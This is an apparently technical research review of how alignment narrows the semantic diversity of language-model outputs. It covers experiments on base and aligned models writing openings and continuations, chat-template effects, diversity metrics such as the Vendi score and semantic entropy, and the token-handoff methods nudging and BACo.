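A token that has influence without narrowing replaces some subjects with others but leaves the range equally wide. In the example with four subjects, always writing o\* has an influence of 0.62, measured as L2 distance, and a narrowing of 1.14 bits. If the aligned model samples its token instead of always taking the top one, o_{t,a} becomes an average over the possible tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.

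The continuations after token b are a control, like the third row of the AIME table. They are needed because fixing any token removes one of the base model's choices and may narrow the subjects a little. Only narrowing beyond that level comes from the aligned model's preference. The test must also include token a when its probability in the base model is below the 5% cutoff of Forking Paths Analysis, because rare openings can be the ones that narrow the subjects most.

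Researchers should also repeat the test on mixed texts, where earlier aligned tokens may already have narrowed the range of subjects. This would show whether a later "However" still has an effect after an earlier "Sure" has already had one.

To classify the subjects, researchers could adapt the method that *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) used to compare base and aligned models. The study sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 64 differently worded prompts asking for solutions to climate change. A language model extracted keywords from the answers, and the team sorted them into 48 topics, partly by hand. A manual check found 89% of the assignments correct. Because the method counts only relevant keywords, a base model's rambling doesn't increase its measured variety, as it can with the branching factor. Stories would need other categories, such as the setting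 or the main character's problem.

Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low, by roughly (K − 1) / 2S nats for S texts about K possible subjects. With 48 subjects and 100 texts, the error is about 0.34 bits, over three times the mutual information in the four-subject example. The error is larger when the texts cover more subjects, so an uncorrected comparison would tend to underestimate the narrowing.

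The amount of computation would be manageable. With 100 prompts, the first 20 positions of each text, and three sets of 100 continuations of 300 tokens at each position, the models would write 180 million tokens, about a tenth as many as in the dataset for *Forking Fast*.

Even if how far alignment shifts a token correlates only weakly with how much that token narrows the text's subject, letting the aligned model write the stylistic tokens could still reduce semantic diversity. Every text has an opening, and a single token there could rule out many subjects, even if hundreds of commas and line breaks rule out none.

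## What remains of the narrowing when the opening is held fixed

If the aligned model's stories are narrower only because of its openings, the base and aligned models should produce the same range of stories once both start with the same words. If later choices, such as the hero's name or the setting, narrow the stories, the aligned model's range should stay narrower. This matters because a base model that writes the content can restore only the variety that alignment removed from the content.

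### Four combinations of opening and continuation

Either model can write the opening, and either can write the rest. The two positions agree about texts with a single author and disagree about the mixed ones:

| Opening by | Continuation by | Prediction if the modes lie in the opening | Prediction if they lie in later content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Varied | Varied |
| Aligned model | Base model | Narrow | Varied |
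| Base model | Aligned model | Varied | Narrow |
| Aligned model | Aligned model | Narrow | Narrow |

A stylistic handoff is closest to the second row, although the aligned model also writes some of the later tokens in a real handoff.

Let H_AB be the entropy of the subjects when the aligned model writes the opening and the base model continues, with H_BB, H_BA and H_AA for the other cases. The total loss of variety then splits into two parts:

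H_BB − H_AA = (H_BB − H_AB) + (H_AB − H_AA)

The first bracket is the loss from the aligned model's openings. The second is the further loss when the aligned model also continues from them, and a handoff to the base model can avoid only this part. In an invented example, the base model alone has a spread of 3 bits, or eight effective subjects, and the aligned model alone has 1 bit, or two subjects. If the base model has a spread of 2.5 bits when it continues from aligned openings, the openings account for 0.5 bits of the 2-bit loss and the continuations for 1.5, so a handoff recovers three quarters of the loss.

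The remaining case, H_BA, shows whether the two reductions in diversity depend on each other. Suppose the aligned model also has 2.5 bits after the base model's openings. Its continuations then reduce diversity by only 0.5 bits, compared with 1.5 after its own openings. The aligned model would be narrow mainly when it writes both parts, so asking which part contains the modes would make little sense.

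A simpler experiment gives both models the same opening, so any difference in their subjects must arise at a later token. If the aligned model's subjects are still less varied, some of the collapse happens after the opening. The experiment doesn't measure how much more variety is lost when each model chooses its own first words.

### Stories that begin "Once upon a time"

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They asked the instruction-tuned versions for a story beginning with "Once upon a time" and gave the base versions those four words to continue. Another language model then labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural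 context, type of world and imagery. The score, a form of semantic entropy, is the entropy of these labels across stories, averaged over the attributes.

The base models' stories were more varied than the instruction-tuned models' stories. The gap widened with size, because larger base models scored higher on variety and larger tuned models scored lower. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, made their stories more varied but did not close the gap.

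The paper shows these results only as a graph, but it gives exact scores for smaller models that the researchers trained themselves:

| Parameters | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Here the gap doesn't grow steadily with model size. If the scores are in bits, as the entropies of the paper's training sets are, the largest base model has about 380 effective labels per attribute and its fine-tuned version has about 120. Both numbers probably overstate the variety, because the labelling model could use any word, so "forest" and "woods" would count as two locations.

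Springer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the fine-tuning data. The more closely a model fitted that data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples reduced variety further. They also fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. When the training set covered fewer topics, so did the model's stories. Real instruction datasets contain far more than five topics, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model what to write about as well as how to write it, contrary to a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

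The gap is therefore good evidence that some of the collapse happens after the opening. It is weaker evidence that a stylistic handoff would undo that collapse, because the aligned model may lose some of the variety at function-word phrases such as "there was a" or "in a", and a router may still let it write those.

Some of the base models' variety may also be of little use. They had no instruction to write a story, and "Once upon a time" can begin a memoir or an advertisement as well as a fairy tale. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that many base model outputs are poor or off topic, but the base models' story scores include all of those outputs.

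*Narrative Flattening* (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B, from the base model to the end of training, continue human stories from a public website, a prompt-guided collection and *The New Yorker*, so its findings don't depend on a single stock phrase. It found that post-training reduced the variation in theme, emotion and style. Since every version continued the same human text, this loss too must come from the continuation.

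### The chat template before the first word

In the "Once upon a time" test, the instruction-tuned models and the base models were not continuing exactly the same text, even though the visible opening was the same. The instruction-tuned models were also given a request, which normally comes inside a chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's answer.

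Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured how much the template matters by removing it from the prompts of instruction-tuned models in stages:

1. The full template contains all the usual markers.
2. A fake template has the same layout, but with meaningless markers in place of the real ones.
3. A minimal dialogue has only the plain words "user" and "assistant" as labels.
4. A bare prompt contains only the request.

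The comparison between the full template and the bare prompt covered five models and nine tasks. Three tasks used common-sense questions and sentences, three involved completing stories, and three involved generating news, travel recommendations and book recommendations. For the first six tasks, each model answered 512 prompts ten times, and the diversity score was the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt. For the other three, each model wrote 1,024 responses, and the score was the entropy of their topics, places or titles.

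The bare prompt gave more varied responses than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons, including all 15 on stories. The increase on story tasks ranged from 18% to 122%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the average distance between two completions of a short everyday story rose from 0.19 to 0.38. One model wrote mostly science headlines with the template, but also covered sports, health and politics without it. The entropy scores are harder to interpret because many exceed 1, the maximum the paper's formula should allow.

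The markers explain only part of the effect. In a smaller comparison of all four formats, the minimal dialogue gave more variety than the full or fake template but much less than the bare prompt. The plain label "assistant" was apparently enough to cause some of the narrowing. Yun and colleagues also found that the template lowered next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens, so the models were more predictable from the start of their answers.

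This supports the view that early cues matter. The same weights produced a wider range of stories after a different prompt, so alignment can't have erased that range completely. But the bare prompt may widen the range by partly switching the alignment off. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and tested it without one. Its accuracy dropped from 39% to 24% on school maths, below the base model's 26%, and from 31% to 16% on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions, below the base model's 18%. Its answers to general questions also got higher reward-model scores with the template.

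Another of their experiments separates the template from the training. They fine-tuned the same base model on the same data without any template, then prompted it in that format. The table gives the average distance between story completions:

| Format in training | Format in the test | WritingPrompts | ROCStories | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
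| Template | Bare prompt | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 |
| Bare prompt | Bare prompt | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 |

The last two rows are similar only for WritingPrompts, although Yun and colleagues describe them as similar. On the other two tasks, the model that was never given a template was nearly as narrow as the one that always was. This suggests that a model learns to give narrow answers in whatever format it was trained on, and that removing the template helps largely because the prompt no longer looks like the training data.

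Later work confirms that the template reduces variety. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared it with a prompt that the model completes, and the template gave lower diversity on all but one measure for one model. It also gave lower quality, contrary to what Yun and colleagues found, so how removing it affects quality seems to depend on the task and on how researchers judge the answers. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 14 models. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows appeared as well. The paper supports this with a plot and a few examples but doesn't count the metaphors.

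None of these studies shows how a template affects a base model. The effect may be much weaker, because a base model has had no instruction training that ties the markers to a certain kind of answer. But its training data probably included plain dialogues between a user and an assistant from the internet, and it could have learned some of the same habits from those.

### Three training lines and a test without written reasoning

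Yun and colleagues found that the prompt can restore some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made while the model generates text can't fix the problem, because the loss is in the model's weights. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and disputed questions. Each version wrote 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They measured the variety of word sequences, the distance in meaning between responses, how much the responses logically contradicted each other, and the effective number of modes.

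The models belong to three training lines. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, the Instruct line learns to answer directly, and the RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The percentages below are changes in the average distance in meaning, relative to the base model:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
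|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

Instruct training starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so the smaller loss of variety in Instruct's first column means that broader data had already restored some of it. Fine-tuning on the right examples can therefore also increase a model's variety.

RL-Zero never learns from example answers and keeps nearly all of the base model's variety, though on stories a language model judge preferred its texts to the base model's only about half the time. The retained variety fits both positions, because a model that sees no examples picks up neither their openings nor their subjects. Every comparison between texts written entirely by a model before training and texts written entirely by a model after it also fits both positions.

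The most relevant experiment prevents the Think models from reasoning in writing. Karouzos and colleagues placed an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so the model went straight to its answer. Written reasoning comes before the answer and works much like a very long opening. If it caused the narrowing, the answers should become more varied without it:

| Task | Base model | Think with reasoning | Think without reasoning |
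|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Disputed questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Summaries of forum posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Removing the reasoning recovered only about 13% of the lost variety on stories and practically none on maths. By the paper's own figures, it recovered over 80% on summaries of forum posts, which contradicts the paper's statement that no task recovered diversity. The summaries also got much worse. A judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning, so much of the regained variety may be variety among bad summaries.

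For stories, then, the reasoning text is not the main cause of the collapse. The format may still play a part, because the test removes only the reasoning. Other signs that an assistant is about to answer remain, and the aligned model still chooses the first words of the story. The two papers are compatible if the weights contain a wide range of stories but the model produces only a narrow range whenever the prompt looks like a request to an assistant.

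### When the base model opens and the aligned model continues

Karouzos and colleagues cover only texts that a single model wrote alone, and Yun and colleagues changed only an aligned model's input. The comparison by Springer and colleagues comes closer to texts written partly by each model, because the base and aligned models both continued from words that either might have written. Other researchers have given base models an assistant's opening to continue, at least for short metaphors. The reverse case, in which a base model writes an ordinary opening and an aligned model continues it, has had little testing. No published study appears to count the subjects of such stories.

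The nearest substitute is the training method that Springer and colleagues propose as a remedy for mode collapse:

1. Before pre-training, a language model adds short notes to the documents, such as their topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write such notes as well as ordinary text.
2. During fine-tuning, the model sees a request, a set of notes and an answer. It learns from the words of the answer but almost never from the notes, so its choice of notes should stay close to what it learned in pre-training.
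3. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes its own notes and then a story that follows them.

A single set of weights produces both the notes and the story, but it behaves more like a base model in the notes and more like an aligned one in the story. In one example, the notes name Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, but the story that follows is about a woman named Amira and a shadow. In the largest model, the method raised the story score from 6.88 to 8.30, closing 85% of the gap to the base model. In the two smaller models, it closed 73% and 56%.

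When the same models skipped the notes and began with the story, their scores fell to between 6.26 and 7.01, about the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the text that came first made the difference. This is consistent with the view that modes lie in the opening. The result shows that an aligned model can write well-varied stories when something else has already picked the subject. It is little evidence of whether a base model's choice of greeting would have the same effect, because notes that name a city and a character are pure content, unlike "Sure" or "Once upon a time".

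The size of the improvement depends on which judge labels the stories. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the largest model scored 8.10 with the method and 7.39 with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of 0.71, which is half as large as before. This check didn't include the base model.

Kim and No's experiments with rare first words are only weak evidence here, because the words came from the aligned model's own candidates and were used to start maths solutions.

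A wider range of subjects might also leave stories alike in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that how stories begin and how their emotions rise and fall became less varied even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity. An aligned model that continues a base model's opening might keep the unusual setting but still give the story the usual emotional course.

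Researchers could fill this gap without any new training. They could save the first 5, 20 and 50 tokens of stories by each model, have both models continue every opening, and compare the subjects across the four combinations of opening and continuing model. Varying the length would show how much the base model has to write before the aligned model stops returning to its most common subjects.

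## Measuring diversity of meaning when the style is shared

In a stylistic handoff, the aligned model writes the openings of most texts, which makes the texts more alike by design. Many diversity measures compare whole texts, so their scores can fall when only the openings have become more similar. A base model can also score high on these measures for introducing the same idea in ten ways.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, gives examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the model opened its five answers in five different ways but recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, it used much the same opening each time, but its five answers contained four different numbers.

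### Ten answers with two subjects

Suppose a model answers the request "Suggest an animal for a children's story" ten times, with seven foxes and three bears. The entropy of the animals is

H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

With logarithms to base 2, this is 0.88 bits. The exponential of 0.61 is 1.84, so the group is a little less varied than one with two equally common animals.

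In one version of the group, every answer starts with "How about", as in "How about a fox". In the other, each answer starts with a two-word opening such as "Why not" or "Perhaps choose", and no two openings share a word. The animals are the same in both versions, so a measure of subject diversity should give both the same score.

**Distinct n-grams.** The simplest measure counts sequences of N words, called n-grams:

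Distinct-N = different n-grams / all n-grams

The ten answers contain 40 words. With the shared opening, they use only five different words ("how", "about", "a", "fox" and "bear"), so Distinct-1 is 0.125. With ten openings, they use 23, so Distinct-1 is 0.575.

**Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns each text i into a list of numbers, eᵢ. The measure is the average distance over all pairs of texts:

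D = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The cosine is close to 1 for texts the model places close together. Real embeddings mix everything in a text, but to keep the calculation simple, this example assumes that half the similarity comes from the opening and half from the animal. Of the 45 pairs, 24 have the same animal and 21 have different ones. With the shared opening, the average distance is 21 × 0.5 / 45, or 0.23. With ten different openings, it is (24 × 0.5 + 21 × 1) / 45, or 0.73.

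**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from the same pairwise similarities but estimate an effective number of different texts. They put the similarities of n texts into a table K with n rows and n columns, divide it by n, and compute its eigenvalues λ. These are n numbers that add up to 1, and a large one usually stands for a group of similar texts. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

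VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, for identical texts, to n, for n texts with nothing in common. With the shared opening, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.80 and 0.20, and the score is 1.64. With ten different openings, they are 0.40, 0.20 and eight of 0.05, and the score is 6.60. Even ten texts about foxes would score 5.35 if their openings all differed, far more than the texts about foxes and bears with a shared opening.

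The openings don't affect the Vendi score if the similarity is 1 for the same animal and 0 for different ones. The score is then the exponential of the entropy, here 1.84. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that are more sensitive to rare items or to duplicates. For labelled subjects, the version most sensitive to duplicates equals 1 divided by the largest share, here 1 / 0.7 or 1.43, so it is useful for detecting a single dominant mode.

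**Equivalence classes.** *NoveltyBench* sorts answers into classes c and counts the classes among k answers:

distinct_k = |{c₁, …, c_k}|

Two answers are in different classes only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore belong to the same class. A classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, compares each new answer with a random member of each existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does.

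The foxes and bears form two classes in both versions if the classifier makes no mistakes. On 100 test pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. If a classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers at random one time in five, ten equivalent answers would form about two classes on average. Wang and colleagues used this method in their pilot, so some of the aligned model's 2.58 clusters may come from classification errors.

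**Semantic entropy.** The number of classes is also the same for a 9–1 split as for a 5–5 split. Semantic entropy takes the shares into account:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in class c, so the score is 0.61 nats in both versions. Some researchers weight each answer by the model's probability for the whole text instead of counting answers. This can favour short answers heavily, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token.

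Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the entropy. A model that picks the fox 70% of the time will produce between five and nine foxes in about 92% of groups of ten, and across those groups the estimated entropy ranges from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Researchers therefore need many prompts or larger groups to detect a modest change.

| Measure | One shared opening | Ten different openings | Opening removed |
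|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.125 | 0.575 | 0.15 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Vendi score | 1.64 | 6.60 | 1.84 |
| Equivalence classes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 nats | 0.61 nats | 0.61 nats |

It is less clear how strongly real embeddings respond to style. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different prompts and found an average similarity of 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models, so a model's own style added almost nothing. They couldn't determine whether style matters more among answers to the same prompt, the case that matters for a handoff. They also cite a 2021 test by Tevet and Berant in which all the neural measures became worse at detecting differences in content once differences in form were evened out. A handoff also evens out form, so embedding distance may be least reliable for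 mixed texts.

### Length, nonsense and temperature

Longer answers lower Distinct-N because they repeat common words. Writing each of the ten answers twice would halve Distinct-1 without changing the subjects. The measure therefore penalizes aligned models for their longer answers. An embedding covers the whole text, so a shared greeting probably affects the distance between embeddings and the Vendi score less in a long story than in a four-word suggestion. The main difficulty with equivalence classes and semantic entropy is that a long answer may contain several subjects.

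Incoherent text can raise all five scores, even those based on meaning. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise gets a high Vendi score, as well as high average distance and n-gram diversity. If three of the seven foxes turn into three unrelated pieces of nonsense, the group has five classes and an entropy of 1.42 nats, so the effective number of subjects rises from 1.84 to 4.13.

*NoveltyBench* therefore also reports a utility score that includes quality:

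utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × 1[answer i starts a new class] × uᵢ

A reward model scores the quality uᵢ from 1 to 10, and p = 0.8 is the assumed chance that a user asks for another answer. Repeated answers add nothing to the utility. Of the 20 models tested, Llama-3.2-1B had the most classes, 6.74 in ten answers, but its utility was 2.81. Gemma 2 27B had fewer classes, 3.03, but a higher utility of 3.77.

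A higher temperature also raises all the scores, partly by making rare subjects more common and partly by adding odd wording and errors. If the choice between fox and bear is a single token, a temperature of 2 changes the 70–30 split to 60–40 and the entropy to 0.67 nats. A temperature of 0.5 changes the split to 84–16 and the entropy to 0.43 nats. A comparison between a handoff and a single model should use the same temperature for both, or cover a range of temperatures and report quality as well.

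### Removing the opening or labelling the subject

Researchers can cut off the opening before they score the texts, as Kim and No did with the first token. This removes the similarity of the opening words but keeps their effect on the rest of the text, which is the effect being studied. In the ten-answer example, both versions then get the same score on every measure.

The end of the opening is harder to identify in real texts. A base model may start with the subject, so cutting the first two words from "Fox or badger" would leave only "badger". Cutting the opening also leaves the aligned model's later connecting words and list markers in place, so the mixed texts may still look more alike than their subjects are.

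Labelling each text for its subject avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what counts as a subject. Different methods can give very different counts for the same texts. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues had collected. Three ways of clustering the embeddings gave 42, 5 and 4 groups, while a language model that labelled what each text compared time to found 144 different comparisons. The labels also showed that a river appeared in 90.2% of the texts, which can't be seen from any of these counts.

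Answers that offer a choice also make diversity harder to measure. In a separate set of 750 metaphors, 132 answers listed several comparisons. Counting every comparison gave an effective number of 6.23, but counting only answers with a single comparison gave 1.86. A report on a handoff should therefore state how it counted such lists.

Some texts also don't fit any label. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for more original metaphors, one prompt raised the effective rank of the embeddings, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. But the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest prompts, so the count of labelled ideas may leave out some new ones.

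Language models that label or judge texts can favour writing like their own, and their ratings can change with the wording of the instructions. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has yet validated a measure of semantic similarity on the kind of open-ended prompts that researchers now use. At a minimum, researchers could repeat the fox-and-bear test on real texts by swapping only the openings and scoring the texts again. If the score changes much, the measure still depends on the openings.

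### How much of the base model's diversity is worth keeping

Even with a perfect measure of subject, we would still have to decide how much diversity a handoff should preserve. Lake and colleagues argue that alignment mostly removes unhelpful material and combines the rest into longer answers. If they are right, a handoff that restored all of the base model's diversity would also restore the unhelpful material.

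In one test, GPT-4 labeled the position of each answer to a disputed question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The score for each question was the entropy of the labels of its five answers, which is semantic entropy with positions as the classes. The aligned model was more consistent than the base model because it usually answered "both".

Semantic entropy can therefore be lower for the more informative set of answers. If a base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the aligned model answers "both" five times, the entropy is zero, although each answer presents both positions.

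In another experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 base models imitate aligned ones without further training, by giving them a few sample answers and a summary of the aligned model's answer. On open-ended questions, the most similar of five base model answers had an average word overlap of 0.33 with the aligned answer, compared with 0.34 between two aligned answers. This favours the base model, because it compares the best of five answers with an average. Still, the result suggests that aligned answers are within the range of what the base model can write.

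The evidence that nothing useful was lost is weaker than it looks. The researchers drew only five samples per question, at a temperature of 0.5. When there are two options, one with a probability of 5% at a temperature of 1 has a probability of only about 0.3% at 0.5, so rare but useful answers would hardly ever have appeared. An aligned answer of several hundred words is also likely to cover the content of a short base model answer, regardless of what alignment has removed. And GPT-4 may have rated some base model answers as unhelpful because they were brief or badly written, even if they contained a good idea.

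Their argument still shows that the base model's raw score is the wrong target. In the group with four foxes, three bears and three pieces of nonsense, the effective number of subjects is 4.13, but only 1.98 among the seven usable answers. A handoff that produced foxes and bears about equally often would score less than half as high as the base model but keep all the useful variety.

### Repetition in requests for a single idea

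In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found repetition even when a request was for a single idea, so that an answer had no reason to combine several. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

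Making sampling more random helped only a little. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the top one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found a much smaller share above 0.8 among pairs with different ideas.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pre-training data, alignment or something else. Their results count against the idea that aligned answers are alike only because each one is comprehensive, but they don't show how many good mottos a base model would have written.

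*NoveltyBench* has a more useful comparison, because eight of its authors answered 100 of the prompts themselves. They named eight different cars, while GPT-4o kept recommending the same one. Under ordinary sampling, the three models in this comparison gave less varied answers than the eight people. The human answers weren't nonsense or long lists, so the difference can't be only useless variety. When the models had their earlier answers in context and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as the human ones, which suggests that the models could produce other good answers but rarely sampled them.

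Human answers are also an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably name the same car every time, and that users may want a consistent recommendation. For stories and other requests where users want variety, a better target for a handoff is the range of subjects among the base model's acceptable answers, with human answers as a check where researchers can collect them. For disputed questions, the score should also count the positions within each answer, since one answer that mixes positions may cover what the base model would spread over five answers.

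## Two handoff rules and what their mixed texts show

Two published methods, nudging and BACo, have a base model and an aligned model write open-ended answers together, and use the base model's uncertainty to decide which model writes next. Fei and colleagues designed nudging to make a base model follow instructions, while Wang and colleagues designed BACo to produce answers that are varied as well as good. When the base model is unsure, nudging takes the next word from the aligned model, but BACo's basic rule takes it from the base model.

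A base model's own texts fork mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token. If the aligned model's modes return when it writes the forking tokens, then nudging should bring those modes back and BACo should mostly avoid them.

### Opposite uses of the same signal

Both rules compare a threshold γ with p, the probability of the base model's top-ranked token:

Nudging: the aligned model writes if p < γ, and the base model writes otherwise.

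BACo-P: the base model writes if p < γ, and the aligned model writes otherwise.

The table applies both rules to invented positions in a story, with γ = 0.5:

| Next word | Value of p | Nudging | BACo-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the response | 15% | Aligned | Aligned |
| Animal after "Once there was a" | 30% | Aligned | Base |
| "a" or "the" after "Billy woke up in" | 94% | Base | Aligned |
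| "time" after "Once upon a" | 99% | Base | Aligned |

The first row is the same for both because BACo always gives the first word to the aligned model.

In the earlier dragon example, nudging would put a dragon in 95% of the stories, as the aligned model does on its own, and BACo-P would put one in 30%, as the base model does. The third row shows the opposite risk. In the earlier example where the aligned model reverses the base model's odds of "a" and "the", nudging would keep the base model's outcomes, while BACo-P would raise one outcome's share from 24% to 86%. So BACo-P can still bring in the aligned model's modes where the base model is confident and the aligned model prefers something else.

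Such positions seem to be a minority, since p was below 0.5 at most of the shifted positions in the token analysis in *Nudging*. With this threshold, BACo-P would have the base model write most of the tokens that alignment shifts, so on its own it is hardly a stylistic handoff.

Few positions had a p that low, so the base model would write only about one token in nine under BACo-P, and about eight in nine under nudging. But BACo-P leaves the uncertain choices to the base model, whereas under nudging the base model could write most of a text without choosing its subject. These shares come from greedy answers to maths problems and would differ in a sampled story.

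### Nudging in practice

Fei and colleagues insert whole words instead of single tokens. The aligned version of Llama 2 usually started its maths answers with "Sure", and the base model then tended to add "ly". Answers that started with "Surely" were usually worse. If the aligned model writes "Sure," with the comma, the base model can't extend the word. So a seemingly purely stylistic choice affected how well the base model answered.

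With thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4, the aligned model supplied about 10% of the tokens in most tests. Most were words such as "Great", "In" and "Here" or list markers such as "1." The base model Gemma-2-27B averaged 12.4% accuracy on 11 benchmarks, and a small aligned model with 2 billion parameters averaged 55.7%. Together they averaged 70.3%, close to the large aligned model's 74.4%.

In one maths problem, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. The base model Llama-2-70B answered at once that 21 students didn't make the cut. With nudging, the aligned model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's". These phrases contain no arithmetic, but they led the base model to work through the steps and reach the correct answer, 17.

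This influence is useful when there is one correct answer. It could reduce variety when there are many good ones, but Fei and colleagues didn't test this. They used greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt produced only one response. The diversity results for nudging come from Wang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for BACo.

Results with newer models also weaken the assumption that the base model is the better source of content. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudged the larger base model Llama-3-70B, the pair did worse than the small aligned model alone on many benchmarks. For example, the pair solved 68.5% of GSM8K problems, while the small model solved 73.3%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's additional training in maths, code and reasoning. Wang and colleagues also ran their main tests on Llama 3, but with base and aligned models of the same size.

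### How BACo writes a response

In BACo, the aligned model starts the text and controls when it ends, and a router picks the model for each word in between. The router checks its rules in order and follows the first one that applies. If a model draws the end marker where the aligned model doesn't rank it first, the decoder excludes the marker and draws again.

Wang and colleagues always have the aligned model write the first token because early tokens influence the rest of the text and because the two models disagree more at the start. They say that they follow *Nudging* in this, but in that paper's algorithm the aligned model writes the first word only if the base model is unsure. The result is often the same, since base models tend to be unsure at the start.

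Switching only between words keeps one model from finishing a word the other started, as in "Surely". The stopping rule addresses two other problems. A base model may repeat itself or keep listing things, while an aligned model may stop too soon when continuing an unfamiliar text. The rule doesn't fully solve the second problem. One of ten responses to a request for a joke was just "Here's one for ya." The router switched models after "ya.", and the text ended there. Early endings became more common at settings where the base model wrote more of the text.

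Under two further rules, the kind of token determines which model writes it. With -PUNC, the aligned model writes punctuation and formatting, such as line breaks. With -FC, it writes function words, such as "and" or "if", while the base model writes content words. The -FC rule is closest to handing off only stylistic tokens.

Wang and colleagues got their best results with a combination called -P-PUNC, but they describe it in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the router first checks for punctuation and then applies the -P rule to everything else. According to the appendix, the base model writes if *any one* of two conditions holds: its next token isn't punctuation or formatting, or it is unsure. The two versions give different results in two of four cases:

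| Next token | Base model | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Unsure | Base writes | Base writes |
| Word | Sure | Aligned writes | Base writes |
| Punctuation | Unsure | Aligned writes | Base writes |
| Punctuation | Sure | Aligned writes | Aligned writes |

The main text's version of -P-PUNC fits the results better. Under the appendix's version, the base model would write nearly every word at any threshold γ, so γ would hardly affect quality. But in one test with a low threshold, -P-PUNC matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter aligned model. The appendix's description of -P-FC has the same problem, because it gives function words to the base model, which is the reverse of the -FC rule.

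### Coverage and Dominance

Each value of γ gives a different balance between quality and diversity, so Wang and colleagues compare whole curves instead of single settings. They first rescale the quality q and the diversity d of each setting:

x = (q − q_base) / (q_aligned − q_base)

y = (d − d_aligned) / (d_max − d_aligned)

The scores q_base, q_aligned and d_aligned are those of the two models on their own at a temperature of 1, and d_max is the highest possible diversity score. A setting with x = 1 and y = 0 therefore matches the aligned model in both quality and diversity. Wang and colleagues leave out any setting where x or y falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

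**Coverage** is the area under a method's curve:

Coverage = ∫₀¹ y(x) dx

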